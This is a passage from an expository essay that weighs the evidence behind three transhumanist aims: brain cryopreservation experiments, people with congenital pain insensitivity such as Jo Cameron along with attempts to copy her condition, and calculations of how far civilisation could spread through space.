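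Song and her colleagues described the pig experiments in a 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Its abstract, reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*, gives a limit of approximately 14 minutes after cardiac arrest for starting to wash out the blood. According to a New Scientist report shared in a mailing-list thread started by Clark (2026), *Huge leap for brain preservation*, the team saw clear damage when perfusion began at about 18 minutes and excellent preservation when it began at just under 14. On those two results alone, the limit for a pig could be anywhere between those times, and nobody has measured it in people.

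The abstract describes the result as "connectomically traceable whole brains". Song writes more cautiously that the results "appear traceable", and the samples in New Scientist's account came from the brain's outermost layer. Those samples support the claim for the cortex better than for deeper structures, which the preservative also has to reach. Nectome sells the procedure, so it has an interest in the outcome. However, Hayworth, an outsider, took part in the imaging. Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026) credits Hayworth and Song for a picture of well-preserved pig cortex.

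The team cooled the brain only to about −32°C. At that temperature the cryoprotectant keeps ice from forming, and the fixative has already stopped the enzymes, so the brain does not need liquid nitrogen. Nectome estimates that key molecules would degrade by about 0.1 per cent in 6,000 years at around −35°C. The estimate is based on calculations of chemical stability, not on observations of stored brains.

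A demonstration on a single rat gives the storage claim some support. Andrew Critch, a co-founder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, visited Nectome's laboratory to decide whether to recommend an investment. He watched Song give the rat a blood thinner and then drugs that simulated an assisted death, wait five minutes after its heart stopped, and preserve it over the next nine hours. She kept one half of its brain at −32°C and put the other in an oven at 60°C overnight, which she says ages tissue by the equivalent of at least a week at room temperature. Critch picked four slices from each half with a random number generator and took them to a laboratory in Berkeley for imaging. He and the neuroscientists he consulted judged both halves traceable and nearly identical, and he recommended an investment of $550,000, which Nectome has since received. The test suggests that a power cut would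 not ruin a fixed brain, but it does not show that the brain would last 6,000 years.

Nectome's best human result so far is worse than its animal results. A 46-year-old man with the nerve disease ALS donated his body and had an assisted death, and Song began perfusion about 90 minutes later. Some regions of his brain received no preservative. In a region that did, the tissue around the capillaries had swollen and the fibres were indistinct. Hayworth looked at the images and did not think anyone could trace the fibres. Song had hoped that perfusion could wait up to two hours after death, which would have let her work with ordinary hospices, but results like this persuaded her to give up the idea.

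### Human tissue vitrified without fixative

Fahy has continued to work on vitrification without aldehydes. In January 2026 he and his colleagues released a preprint on rabbit brains and on samples from one human brain. The Lifeboat Foundation reproduces its abstract under the title *Ultrastructural and Histological Cryopreservation of Mammalian Brains by Vitrification*. The researchers declared no competing interest, although 21st Century Medicine developed M22, the solution they tested, and their collaborators included the cryonics provider Alcor, which has used M22 since 2005.

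They perfused one group of rabbit brains with M22 for an hour, then vitrified, rewarmed and fixed them. They found no visible ice damage, but the brains had shrunk enough to hide much of their anatomy. In another group, they washed out part of the M22 before fixing the tissue, to see whether the shrinkage would reverse. When they diluted the M22 to 3 molar, neurons looked more normal and synapses were clearly visible. At 1 molar, some neurons had burst, probably because they washed out the M22 too quickly. The team says it has since found a way to wash out all the M22 without this damage, but has not published the data.

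The human donor was Stephen Coles, a researcher on ageing who wanted his brain to be part of the study, according to The Alcor Podcast. He died of cancer at 73. His brain had been short of oxygen for two days before he was legally dead, then spent three hours cold and without blood flow before perfusion began. The team perfused the whole brain with M22, took small samples from the cortex, plunged them into liquid nitrogen and stored them for four years.

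The samples formed no ice when the team cooled or warmed them. Under an electron microscope, the cells and synapses were dehydrated but mostly intact. When the team rehydrated some samples, the neurons regained their usual shapes. However, *Honey, I shrunk the brain* points out that the team examined the rehydrated samples only with a light microscope, which cannot show whether the finest fibres are still connected. In the electron microscope images, the tissue is so compressed that broken membranes could be hard to spot.

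Fahy's team concludes that vitrification can preserve human brain structure without fixation. The samples support this only for the parts of the brain they came from, though even that is encouraging after such a slow death. They do not show that the connectome was traceable. They also do not show that a whole human brain could vitrify without ice, because a small piece of tissue cools much faster.

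### Tissue that works again

Researchers have restored function only in small pieces of unfixed tissue. An early study, *Cryopreservation of rat hippocampal slices by vitrification*, measured the ratio of potassium to sodium in slices of the hippocampus, a region the brain needs to form new memories. Living cells pump potassium in and sodium out, so the ratio falls when they die. In vitrified slices, the ratio was 91 to 108 per cent of that in untreated slices. Slices that froze instead of vitrifying were severely damaged.

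In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) recorded from mouse tissue to test whether neurons could still signal to one another, which a healthy salt balance does not prove. The work was done mainly at the university in Erlangen, Germany, and appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *PNAS*. German told Funnell (2026), in *Can Cryopreserved Brains Be Brought Back?*, that the tissue "retained core features of function" after warming from −196°C. Recovery was incomplete, and Lifespan Research Institute's *Scientists Successfully Freeze and Rewarm Mouse Brain Slices* reports that the cryoprotectant caused some of the damage. The team also vitrified a whole mouse brain but did not revive a mouse.

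Human neurons can recover from cryopreservation too, at least in the laboratory. *Cryopreservation of human cortical organoids using vitrification* describes tests on organoids, tiny pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. After rewarming, their electrical activity was similar to that of organoids that had never been cryopreserved.

These successes do not extend easily to a whole human brain. Cryoprotectant soaks into a thin slice, but in a whole brain it has to cross the barrier that causes the shrinkage. A large organ also cools unevenly, and the resulting stress can crack the glass. *Higher glass transition temperatures* found that this stress depends strongly on the temperature at which the solution turns to glass, so a different solution might reduce the cracking.

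The table sets out how long each brain went without blood flow and the best result that followed.

| Experiment | Tissue | Delay after blood flow stopped | Best result | Peer-reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ASC paper, 2015 | Whole rabbit and pig brains | None | Traceable | Yes |
| Prize entries, 2016 and 2018 | One rabbit brain, one pig brain | None | Traceable where sampled | No, but outside judges checked them |
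| Nectome preprint, 2026 | Whole pig brains | Just under 14 minutes | Appears traceable where sampled | No |
| Critch's visit to Nectome | One rat brain | 5 minutes | Traceable where sampled | No |
| Nectome's ALS donor | One human brain | About 90 minutes | Damaged, not traceable | No |
| Fahy's preprint, 2026 | Samples from one human brain | 3 hours, in the cold | Cells mostly intact, tracing not shown | No |
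| German and colleagues, 2026 | Mouse hippocampus | Fresh tissue | Much of its function returned | Yes |

### From structure to memory

The only direct evidence that memories can survive vitrification comes from a 2015 study of nematode worms mentioned by Fight Aging!. These worms have about 300 neurons and can revive after warming, so experimenters can test whether they still remember. The study does not show what would happen to memories in a shrunken human brain, or whether anyone could read a memory out of a chemically fixed one.

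To recover a memory from a chemically fixed brain, someone would have to work it out from the tissue, which is far beyond current technology. New Scientist notes that mapping a small part of one mouse's brain took seven years, and a human brain has hundreds of trillions of synapses. A more modest test, which none of the preservation experiments attempted, would be to train each mouse on one of two tasks, preserve and map its brain, and ask a researcher who had seen only the maps to say which task each mouse had learned.

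A traceable connectome might also not be enough to preserve memories. Two synapses can join the same neurons in the same places but differ in strength, and that difference may depend on which proteins are present. Song says that ASC keeps virtually all the proteins, nucleic acids and fats as well as the wiring. If so, a customer's memories could be preserved without knowing which of these molecules store them. The electron microscope images cannot confirm Song's claim because individual proteins are indistinguishable at their resolution, so chemical tests would be needed.

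A preserved person could be savable by Merkle's information-theoretic standard even though nobody can yet read her memories. The experiments suggest that the structure of an animal's brain can survive long-term storage, but they do not test whether that structure encodes memory.

### Ordinary deaths

Most people die without a surgical team present. Harms is 90 per cent confident that most cryonics customers wait more than a day between legal death and preservation, and many spend hours of that time at warm temperatures. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* describes a woman who died by assisted suicide at home. Although she had chosen the time of her death, nobody was there to preserve her brain straight away, and doctors removed it 20 hours later. A sample still contained recognisable synapses, but many small holes had opened up in the tissue around them.

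Brain banks hold tissue preserved after a wider range of delays. In *Expansion microscopy of banked brain tissue*, McKenzie, Keberle and colleagues (2026) compared tissue from six people and two dogs whose brains were fixed between 40 minutes and 91 hours after death. Synapses were visible in every sample, but so were blank spaces, which were larger and more common after longer delays. In an earlier study, *Evaluating ultrastructural preservation quality in banked brain tissue*, Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2025) found that such spaces seemed to hide thin nerve fibres in particular.

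The team had hoped that some of the blank areas were failures of staining. The stains used in electron microscopy mostly mark fats, which may decay faster than proteins, so the team repeated the imaging with a method that stains proteins. Similar spaces appeared, which suggests real changes in the tissue, though not necessarily lost connections. The researchers think most of the spaces are swollen parts of astrocytes, cells that support neurons. The fibres might therefore be squeezed between them and still be connected, but confirming this would require tracing them.

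Drugs that dissolve clots or widen vessels, higher pump pressure and rapid cooling might extend the time limit. *Overcoming Perfusion Impairment in the Ischemic Brain* finds that each could improve perfusion but might harm the tissue in some other way. Another option is to soak the brain in cryoprotectant instead of pumping it through the vessels. Garrood, Keberle and colleagues did this with fixed human brains in *Aldehyde-based cryopreservation of whole brains*, using gradually stronger solutions. The cryoprotectant took about ten months to spread through a whole brain, and brains frozen too soon had apparent ice damage in the white matter. The method makes it possible to store brains that could not be perfused well, but it cannot restore what decayed before the fixative arrived. The paper is a preprint from the same group as the brain-bank study.

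For now, the best results require a planned death. Assisted dying is legal in more than a dozen American jurisdictions and in several other countries, and Oregon limits it to people whom doctors expect to live less than six months. Harms estimates that perhaps three quarters of Americans could in theory qualify, if they could pay and were willing to search for a doctor with a pessimistic prognosis. That estimate seems too high, because a crash or a sudden heart attack leaves no time to apply, and many people with dementia can no longer make a valid request by the time they are near death. Most of the world's 60 million deaths a year happen where assisted dying is illegal.

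Even a planned death may go less smoothly than the rat's in Song's experiment. Drugs that a patient swallows can take hours to kill her, and her brain may be short of oxygen for part of that time, before the 14-minute count begins. Canada allows doctors to inject the drugs, which is faster.

In spring 2026 Nectome was preparing to invite terminally ill people to Oregon, where they would spend a few days with their families before the procedure. An independent doctor would have to prescribe the drugs for the assisted death. Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026) reports that ethicists warn that combining assisted death with a commercial service could test the intent of Oregon's law and raise consent problems. A patient who believes she is pausing her life may agree to end it sooner than she otherwise would, and the animal experiments cannot show whether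 she is right.

Preserving everyone in this way would also require a very large medical service. The procedure took nine hours on Song's rat. If it took no longer on a person, 60 million procedures a year would keep about 62,000 operating theatres busy day and night, even if deaths were spread evenly over the year and every patient died close to a theatre.

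## Evidence from people who feel little pain or distress

A preserved brain would keep its owner's capacity to suffer along with her memories, so the hope of ending suffering needs separate evidence. Some comes from people who feel very little pain or distress. The best known is Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher whom Pearce cites as a model.

### An operation that did not hurt

When Cameron was 66, surgeons in Inverness operated on an arthritic joint at the base of her thumb. Most patients need strong painkillers afterwards. Cameron took only paracetamol and rated her pain 0 out of 10, even after the nerve block had worn off. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019) described her case without naming her in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient*. She told them that she had broken a wrist and had a cut stitched without painkillers, and that Scotch bonnet chillies left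 only a "pleasant glow" in her mouth.

She often burned herself and noticed only when she smelled her own flesh. Her wounds heal quickly, but the examiners found multiple scars on her arms and hands. A year before the thumb operation, she had needed a new hip. The old joint was severely worn, although she said it had never hurt. Pain would probably have sent her to a doctor sooner. She also reported long-standing memory lapses, such as losing a word in mid-sentence or forgetting where she had put her keys. Habib and colleagues found raised anandamide in her blood. Raised anandamide can impair short-term memory in animals, so the lapses may be part of the same condition.

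Cameron said that she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. She scored 0, the lowest possible score, on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. These scores are weaker evidence than they look, because both questionnaires cover the previous two weeks, and plenty of ordinary people would score 0 after a good two weeks. The questionnaires also measure only distress, so they cannot show whether she is happier than other contented people. Her life history is more unusual than her scores, though much of it comes from her own recollection.

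According to Scott Alexander's *Profile* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), she went back to work the day after the funeral of her first husband, who had bipolar disorder and died by suicide. She denied being cold, saying that once you can no longer help one person you have to help everyone else. Alexander adds that she was a special education teacher known for her patience, goes on protests and cries at sad films.

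The example of one kind teacher is good evidence against the claim that people without distress can't be compassionate, but it doesn't show that they generally are. Her bereavement is harder to interpret, because people disagree about whether grief has to hurt.

### How two genetic changes could do this

Cameron has two genetic changes that affect FAAH, the enzyme that breaks down anandamide. The body makes anandamide, which acts on the same receptors as cannabis. The first change is a common variant of the FAAH gene, found in about a quarter of all copies, that makes the enzyme less active. The second is a rare deletion of about 8,000 letters of DNA from one copy of her chromosome 1, including the start of a neighbouring gene that the researchers named FAAH-OUT.

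Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, investigated how a deletion outside the FAAH gene could reduce the enzyme. Their account runs as follows:

1. FAAH-OUT produces an RNA molecule that does not code for a protein. This RNA stays mostly in the cell's nucleus, where it seems to protect the switch that turns on FAAH from chemical tags called methyl groups.
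2. When one copy of FAAH-OUT is damaged, the cell adds more tags. In human kidney cells that the team edited to carry the deletion, the tagged share of the switch rose from about 40 to 65 per cent.
3. The deletion also removes a stretch of DNA that normally boosts FAAH. The edited cells made about half the usual amount of FAAH's RNA.
4. With less of the enzyme, anandamide accumulates. Cameron's blood contained about 70 per cent more than that of four other people, and roughly three times as much of two related fats.
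5. The extra anandamide dampens pain and fear.

The first four steps have direct experimental support, although the details of the first are still uncertain. Evidence for the fifth comes mainly from mice, which feel less pain when they lack the FAAH gene.

The team also compared skin cells from Cameron with cells from four healthy women, and found that more than 1,100 genes differed at least twofold in activity. One of the less active genes in Cameron's cells makes a protein that removes the body's natural opioids, so she may have more of them available. BDNF, a gene linked to mood, was more active. But with only one patient, the comparison can't separate the effects of the deletion from those of her other individual differences, and skin cells may behave differently from neurons.

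This explanation loosely fits her family's experience of pain. Her son has the deletion but not the common variant, and says he feels somewhat less pain than other people. Her mother and daughter, who don't have the deletion, feel pain normally.

The main reason for doubt is that other people may have both changes and feel pain as usual. Alexander reports that a Twitter user searched the UK Biobank, a large database of volunteers' health and genetic data, and found a few people with both changes, none of them unusually resistant to pain. Nobody has published that analysis in a journal, but the concern is reasonable. Habib and colleagues found one similar deletion among 5,008 copies of the chromosome in a public database. If that rate is typical, between one person in 5,000 and one in 10,000 should have both changes, or thousands of people in Britain alone. This estimate rests on a single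 deletion and could be badly wrong, and Cameron went unnoticed until her sixties. Still, it would be surprising if thousands of people like her had all gone unnoticed.

Genetic explanations of pain have failed this kind of test before. *NaV1.7, 1.8 and 1.9 mutations linked to painful channelopathies* found no sign of extra chronic pain among Biobank volunteers who carried mutations that earlier researchers had blamed for painful disorders. The common FAAH variant does seem to affect pain by itself. *FAAH rs324420 Polymorphism* reported that, in a study of breast-surgery patients, women with two copies felt less pain from cold than other women, by their own account, but were far from insensitive to pain. The evidence that Cameron is insensitive to pain is therefore much stronger than the evidence for what causes it.

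### Losing the warning as well

Other people feel no pain because of mutations in SCN9A, the gene for the sodium channel Nav1.7. The channel amplifies small electrical changes in pain-sensing nerves so that the nerves fire. McDermott, Weir and colleagues (2019), in *Defining the Functional Role of NaV1.7 in Human Nociception*, examined people who lacked working Nav1.7. They found no functioning C-fibre nociceptors, the thin nerve fibres that signal damage, and capsaicin, the hot ingredient in chillies, produced a weaker response in the brain.

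Being unable to feel pain can lead to severe harm. A woman described in *Functional confirmation that the R1488\* variant in SCN9A results in complete loss-of-function* had painless burns, fractures and appendicitis. Her young son also had painless burns and fractures, and both he and her sister had mutilated themselves. Xie, Tang and colleagues link the condition to the progressive destruction of bones and joints in *Case Report* (2021).

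People who cannot feel pain because of changes in another gene, NTRK1, can need many medical procedures. *Congenital Pain-Insensitivity Syndromes in Perioperative Anesthesia and Analgesic Target Identification* (Mckenzie, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites a hospital where 35 of these patients had 358 procedures between 1990 and 2013, about ten each. They also cannot sweat normally, so their inability to feel pain may not account for all of these procedures.

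Cameron has had a much easier life, but she has lost some of pain's warning as well as the hurt. Tests on her hands and feet showed reduced sensitivity to painful heat. She relies partly on other senses, including smell. If she leans on a hot stove, she may move her arm because she smells the burn. Many people with SCN9A mutations, including the woman with painless appendicitis, cannot smell and so could not notice a burn this way.

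Pain asymbolia, a condition in which people notice pain but don't find it particularly unpleasant, is clearer evidence that the two can be separated. Alexander thinks Cameron falls somewhere between asymbolia and complete insensitivity to pain. He also warns that a parent would have to argue a small child with asymbolia out of touching the stove. A warning that doesn't hurt is evidently possible, but it may not make people act quickly, which was Bostrom's worry about Pearce's plan.

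A *Case Report* from 2015 describes a 37-year-old woman, born without the ability to feel pain, who developed what she readily called pain after childbirth. It had the features of neuropathic pain, which comes from nerve damage. Her case suggests that the brain can produce pain even in someone who has never felt the ordinary pain of a cut or a burn, so eliminating that ordinary pain would not guarantee a life without pain.

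These cases support but do not establish Pearce's first premise, that a signal without unpleasantness could do everything pain does. Cameron has managed without most of the pain other people feel, but with some damage to her skin and joints. She has also lived among people who feel pain and who design kettles, stoves and safety rules accordingly.

### Trying to copy Cameron

If too little FAAH explains Cameron's condition, a drug that blocks the enzyme might give other people some of the condition's benefits. Drug companies had developed several such drugs before anyone described her case. Pfizer tested one, PF-04457845, on patients with osteoarthritis of the knee, and it did not relieve their pain effectively. Arthritis was a fair test because Cameron's arthritic hip was painless.

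In a 2016 trial of another FAAH inhibitor, BIA 10-2474, one participant died and five others went to hospital, by Alexander's account. Mikaeili and colleagues attribute the brain damage to the drug's effects on proteins other than FAAH. The death is therefore poor evidence that low FAAH is dangerous in itself, and Cameron's good health is evidence that it isn't. But no FAAH inhibitor has yet been approved as a painkiller.

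The most direct attempt to build on her case came from the Far Out Initiative, a small company that Michael Sparks founded in 2023 after conversations with Pearce. It wanted to use small rings of DNA called minicircles to silence FAAH and FAAH-OUT in volunteers at a clinic on the Caribbean island of Roatán. It also planned to breed gene-edited farm animals that would hardly suffer.

The company has since abandoned both plans. The Far Out Initiative's *An Update [May/3/2026], Companion to The Paradise Engineering Manifesto and The Correction* (2026) gives several reasons, including that minicircles would probably not have delivered the genetic change to enough of the right cells. The company also admits that it should have taken the UK Biobank finding seriously before planning any treatment.

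Its strongest reason is the Pfizer trial. According to the company, the drug raised anandamide about tenfold, whereas Cameron's level is only 70 per cent above normal. If a much larger rise did not relieve arthritis pain, a high level in an adult's blood is probably not enough to prevent pain. Cameron's brain developed with low FAAH from the start, and treating an adult may not reproduce the effect. Her blood may also be a poor guide to the anandamide levels in her nerves and brain. The deletion might instead reduce pain in a way that does not depend on anandamide, or it might not be the cause at all.

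Research on a different gene gives the developmental explanation some support. Mckenzie and colleagues report that mice lost much of their response to painful stimuli when scientists deleted the gene PRDM12 before birth, but kept most of it when the deletion came in adulthood. If FAAH works similarly, editing embryos would be more promising than treating adults, and animals would be the obvious place to start. The company's developmental objection does not rule out its old plan for livestock, but the company's doubts about the genetics apply to animals too.

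A farmer would also need the animals to look after themselves. *SCN9A variant in a family of mixed breed dogs* describes two littermates with a natural mutation that did not react to painful stimuli and suffered fractures and burns. A calf with the same condition could walk on a broken leg until someone noticed. Cameron's version might be safer, but the company's update reports no edited livestock in which to test this.

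The Far Out Initiative now hopes to use focused ultrasound on a few brain circuits that it associates with despair, anxiety and the unpleasantness of pain. It wants to calm constant distress while keeping the brain's short-lived responses to real threats. This goal is closer to abolishing involuntary suffering than to abolishing every unpleasant feeling. In May 2026 it was seeking $100,000 to keep going for about a year and had not yet assembled most of its research team, so the plan is still a proposal.

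### Blocking the pain signal

Companies have also tried to imitate the SCN9A mutations with drugs that block Nav1.7, but without success so far. *CRISPR*, a 2025 review of gene editing for anaesthetists, explains that the drugs reached their target poorly or also affected similar channels. Scientists did better in mice by using a modified form of CRISPR to reduce the gene's activity without cutting it. The treatment reduced pain for a long time in three tests and did not impair movement.

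Naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids, can give people born without Nav1.7 some sensitivity to pain. Part of their painlessness may therefore come from the body's own opioids. A drug that blocks the channel for a few days might not increase those opioids, which could be a further obstacle to reproducing the effect. However, one mouse study found that losing the channel stops nerves from firing whether or not these opioids are present, so the explanation is still disputed.

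The success so far is suzetrigine, which blocks a related channel, Nav1.8. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in January 2025 for moderate to severe acute pain. *Suzetrigine, a Nonopioid NaV1.8 Inhibitor for Treatment of Moderate-to-Severe Acute Pain* (Bertoch and colleagues, 2025) reports two large trials in which patients received the drug, a placebo or a standard combination of an opioid and paracetamol. Over 48 hours, suzetrigine reduced pain by an average of about 1 point more than placebo on a scale from 0 to 10 after abdominal surgery, and by about 0.6 points more after bunion surgery. The opioid combination worked about as well as suzetrigine after abdominal surgery and better after bunion surgery.

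In a later study by Vertex, which makes suzetrigine, 90.9 per cent of the 99 patients who took the drug around the time of plastic surgery needed no additional opioids. The study had no control group, and most of the patients also took other painkillers, so it can't show how much suzetrigine contributed.

Suzetrigine is a useful alternative to opioids, but it does not come close to giving anyone a life like Cameron's. Vertex (2026) notes that the human brain does not contain Nav1.8. The drug should therefore not be addictive, but there is also little reason to expect it to relieve grief or depression. Even a perfect painkiller of this kind would leave most of Pearce's programme undone.

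### How far mood has a set-point

The rest of the programme depends on mood, and on Pearce's claim that biology holds each person near a hedonic set-point. The usual evidence comes from twin studies. Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins share about half, so if identical twins are more alike in happiness, genes probably explain part of the difference between people. In *Happiness Is a Stochastic Phenomenon*, Lykken and Tellegen (1996) attributed to genes about half of the variation in well-being at a given time, and an estimated 80 per cent or so of the variation in the part that stays stable over the years. Bartels (2015), in *Genetics of Wellbeing and Its Components*, combined many such studies and estimated the genetic share for well-being at 36 per cent.

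These percentages describe why people in a particular population differ, not how much a change in living conditions could help everyone. Height, for example, is more heritable than happiness, yet better food has made whole nations taller.

Raising well-being by editing genes would also be very hard. Okbay and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic Variants Associated with Subjective Well-Being, Depressive Symptoms, and Neuroticism*, searched the genomes of about 300,000 people and found three variants linked to well-being, each accounting for roughly 0.01 per cent of the variation. A score that combined variants from across the genome predicted only about 1 per cent. If Cameron's two changes really are responsible for her temperament, she is a remarkable exception. Otherwise, raising a child's set-point would probably require a great many edits, each with a tiny benefit and possible side effects.

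The evidence that mood returns to its old level after good or bad luck is weaker than its reputation suggests. Brickman and colleagues (1978), in *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims*, interviewed 22 lottery winners and 29 people whom accidents had paralysed. The winners were not significantly happier than their neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 5, the accident victims rated their present happiness at 2.96, compared with 3.82 for the winners' neighbours. The accident victims were clearly less happy, and nobody had measured their happiness before the accidents, so the study does not show that anyone can adapt to anything, although people often cite it as proof.

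Studies that follow the same people over time deal with that problem. *Long-Term Disability Is Associated with Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2007) used surveys that had questioned people in Germany and Britain before and after they became disabled. Their life satisfaction fell by a moderate to large amount and recovered little in the following years. Gains in life satisfaction can also last. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) found that Swedes who had won large lottery prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, though the effect on their day-to-day happiness was smaller.

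People therefore tend to return to a set-point, but they do not always do so. This weakens Pearce's case for relying on biology, because preventing a paralysing accident could spare someone decades of lower satisfaction without changing their genes. The case still has some force, since some people are miserable in conditions that others enjoy.

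## Calculations of how far civilisation could spread

Nobody has sent a person or a machine to another star, so there are no experiments or human cases for the third aim, spreading beyond Earth. The evidence consists of calculations of how far a civilisation could travel and how many people could live in the places it reached. Some philosophers argue that such large figures should determine what people do now.

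### Lives lost to delay

Almost all starlight now reaches no living thing. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could have used this light, starting with the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and has about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars.

His most cautious estimate assumes that people have ordinary bodies and that an average star supports ten billion of them. His other estimate assumes that people are computer simulations. He cites an estimate that the resources of one star could power 10⁴² operations a second, and assumes that 10¹⁷ a second would match a human brain. Dividing the two gives 10²⁵ minds per star.

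| | People with bodies | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| People per star | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁵ |
| Lives lost per century of delay | 10²³ | 10³⁸ |
| Lives lost per second of delay | 3 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10²⁸ |

The last two rows assume that each life lasts a century. Bostrom rounds the bottom row to "over 10¹³" and "about 10²⁹". Even on the cautious estimate, one second of delay prevents thousands of times as many lives as there are people alive today.

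The right-hand column assumes that simulated brains can feel. If they feel nothing, it contains no lives. The left-hand column does not need this assumption, but Bostrom supposes that ten billion people could live around an average star without describing their habitats. He does reject a higher estimate of 10⁴⁶ lives a century, because it assumes that people could put everything now going to waste to productive use, which no known technology comes close to doing.

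### Delay against risk

These figures seem to make faster technology the most urgent cause in the world. Bostrom argues that safety matters far more, because a civilisation that dies out early never settles anything. The comparison is easier to follow as a formula:

expected lives = p × N × (1 − d/T)

Here p is the chance that civilisation survives to settle space, N is the number of lives possible without delay, d is the delay, and T is how long the resources last. If the resources last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years wastes 1 per cent of them. Raising p from 99 to 100 per cent would make up for that. Raising it from 50 to 51 per cent would make up for nearly 20 million years, because the proportional gain is larger. Bostrom himself estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

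N multiplies the whole formula, so the comparison is the same whether the future could hold 10²³ lives or 10³⁸. The result does depend on T, and on people using the delay to reduce the risk. A civilisation that never left Earth and had a one in a million chance of dying out each year would have about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting 10 million years. But Bostrom points out that the delays anyone can realistically affect are years or decades. A decade is one part in 100 million of a billion years.

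According to the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Astronomical waste*, writers now typically use the phrase from his title to mean the value lost if expansion fails, rather than its original meaning, the value lost through delay.

### Six hours of sunlight

Bostrom assumed that people could reach the stars he counted. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how a civilisation might do it, and extended the journey to billions of galaxies. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature, including self-replication and intelligence, and to automate any task. Their plan has four stages:

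1. Machines take the planet Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of mirrors and generators around the Sun. They begin with one square kilometre of solar panels, and use the energy from each batch of collectors to mine material for the next. The job takes 31 years, with most of the planet going in the last four.
2. The swarm powers electromagnetic launchers that fire probes directly at other galaxies. The probes carry fuel only for braking.
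3. Each probe coasts, brakes with a rocket, lands on something like an asteroid and builds copies of itself from the material there.
4. Its descendants build another swarm and send probes to the other stars in that galaxy.

The table lists the three designs that use rockets to brake. The last column shows how long the launches would take if they used all of the swarm's power.

| Braking rocket | Mass at launch | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies in range | Launch time |
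|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes |

A fusion probe needs about 9 × 10²⁰ joules to reach its speed. Sending two probes to each of 762 million galaxies takes 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules. The swarm captures a third of the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and the launchers lose half of that, so the launches take about 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

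Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the part of the probe that copies itself weighs only 30 grams. They justify this partly by pointing to acorns, which can weigh a gram and grow into trees that make more acorns. But the probe might have to start on bare rock, without the soil, air and rain that an acorn has. If the payload instead weighed 500 tonnes, as in a detailed design from 1980, the fusion launches would take 11,400 years, which is still very short compared with the journey. The conclusion can therefore hold even if 30 grams is a huge underestimate.

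The calculation is much more sensitive to dust. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram could destroy a probe. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about 31 probes must set out for one to reach the farthest galaxies, and they allow for 40. The number needed grows exponentially with the density of dust. If there were ten times as many dangerous grains, their formula would require 31¹⁰ probes, or hundreds of trillions, for each of those galaxies. They accept that even leaving the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies around our own, would then be problematic. They name rocket efficiency as the other weak point.

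Physics cannot show that anyone would want to do this. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that once a civilisation had energy to spare, one determined group would be enough, such as a religious movement or people fleeing a government. The government might then send its own probes to stop them. Their argument is plausible for a society that already owns the swarm, but it does not explain why anyone would dismantle Mercury to build it.

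The probes carry no passengers, because ordinary human bodies would be very hard to keep alive for millions of years between galaxies. The machines would have to make new people on arrival or run emulations from stored data. Storing the data would be comparatively easy, since Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a gram of diamond could in principle hold the brain connections of everyone in Britain. A person alive today who hoped to see another galaxy would probably have to go as a copy, and she could reasonably doubt that the copy would be her.

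### The shrinking reachable universe

The expansion of space limits how far a civilisation could travel, however good its engines are. Gravity holds the Local Group together, but the distances to other groups of galaxies are growing at an accelerating rate. Light aimed at a galaxy far enough away will never arrive, because the gap ahead of it grows faster than the light can cross it.

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that civilisation could reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, less than 5 per cent of those in the observable universe. About three of them become unreachable each year.

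Each year of delay puts about three galaxies out of reach, or about one part in 5 billion of the reachable volume. Ord calculates that waiting a million years would lose 0.02 per cent of the galaxies, and waiting 50 million years would lose 1 per cent. A delay of a billion years would lose about 20 per cent. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group would remain within reach. By this measure, delay loses even less than Bostrom suggested, and Ord concludes that a year's wait would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success by one part in 5 billion.

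Speed matters far more than the starting date. The reachable distance is proportional to speed, so a craft that maintained a tenth of light speed could reach a thousandth of the volume reachable at light speed. At half light speed, Ord's method gives an eighth of 20 billion galaxies, or 2.5 billion, while Armstrong and Sandberg calculate 116 million. Most of the difference arises because Armstrong and Sandberg assume that probes coast, so the expansion of space gradually slows them, while Ord assumes that travellers stop along the way and accelerate again. Armstrong and Sandberg also assume fewer galaxies in a given volume.

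Ord's paper also suggests that Bostrom may have overestimated the waste. Stars turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent of its mass as energy. If future engineers could use that energy, the starlight lost before they arrived would hardly matter. Simulated people might gain by waiting, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature and the universe is cooling. In 500 billion years, the same energy could in theory support a trillion times as much computing. Ord warns that hardware might not work reliably in such cold, and some physicists have questioned the idea that waiting would help.

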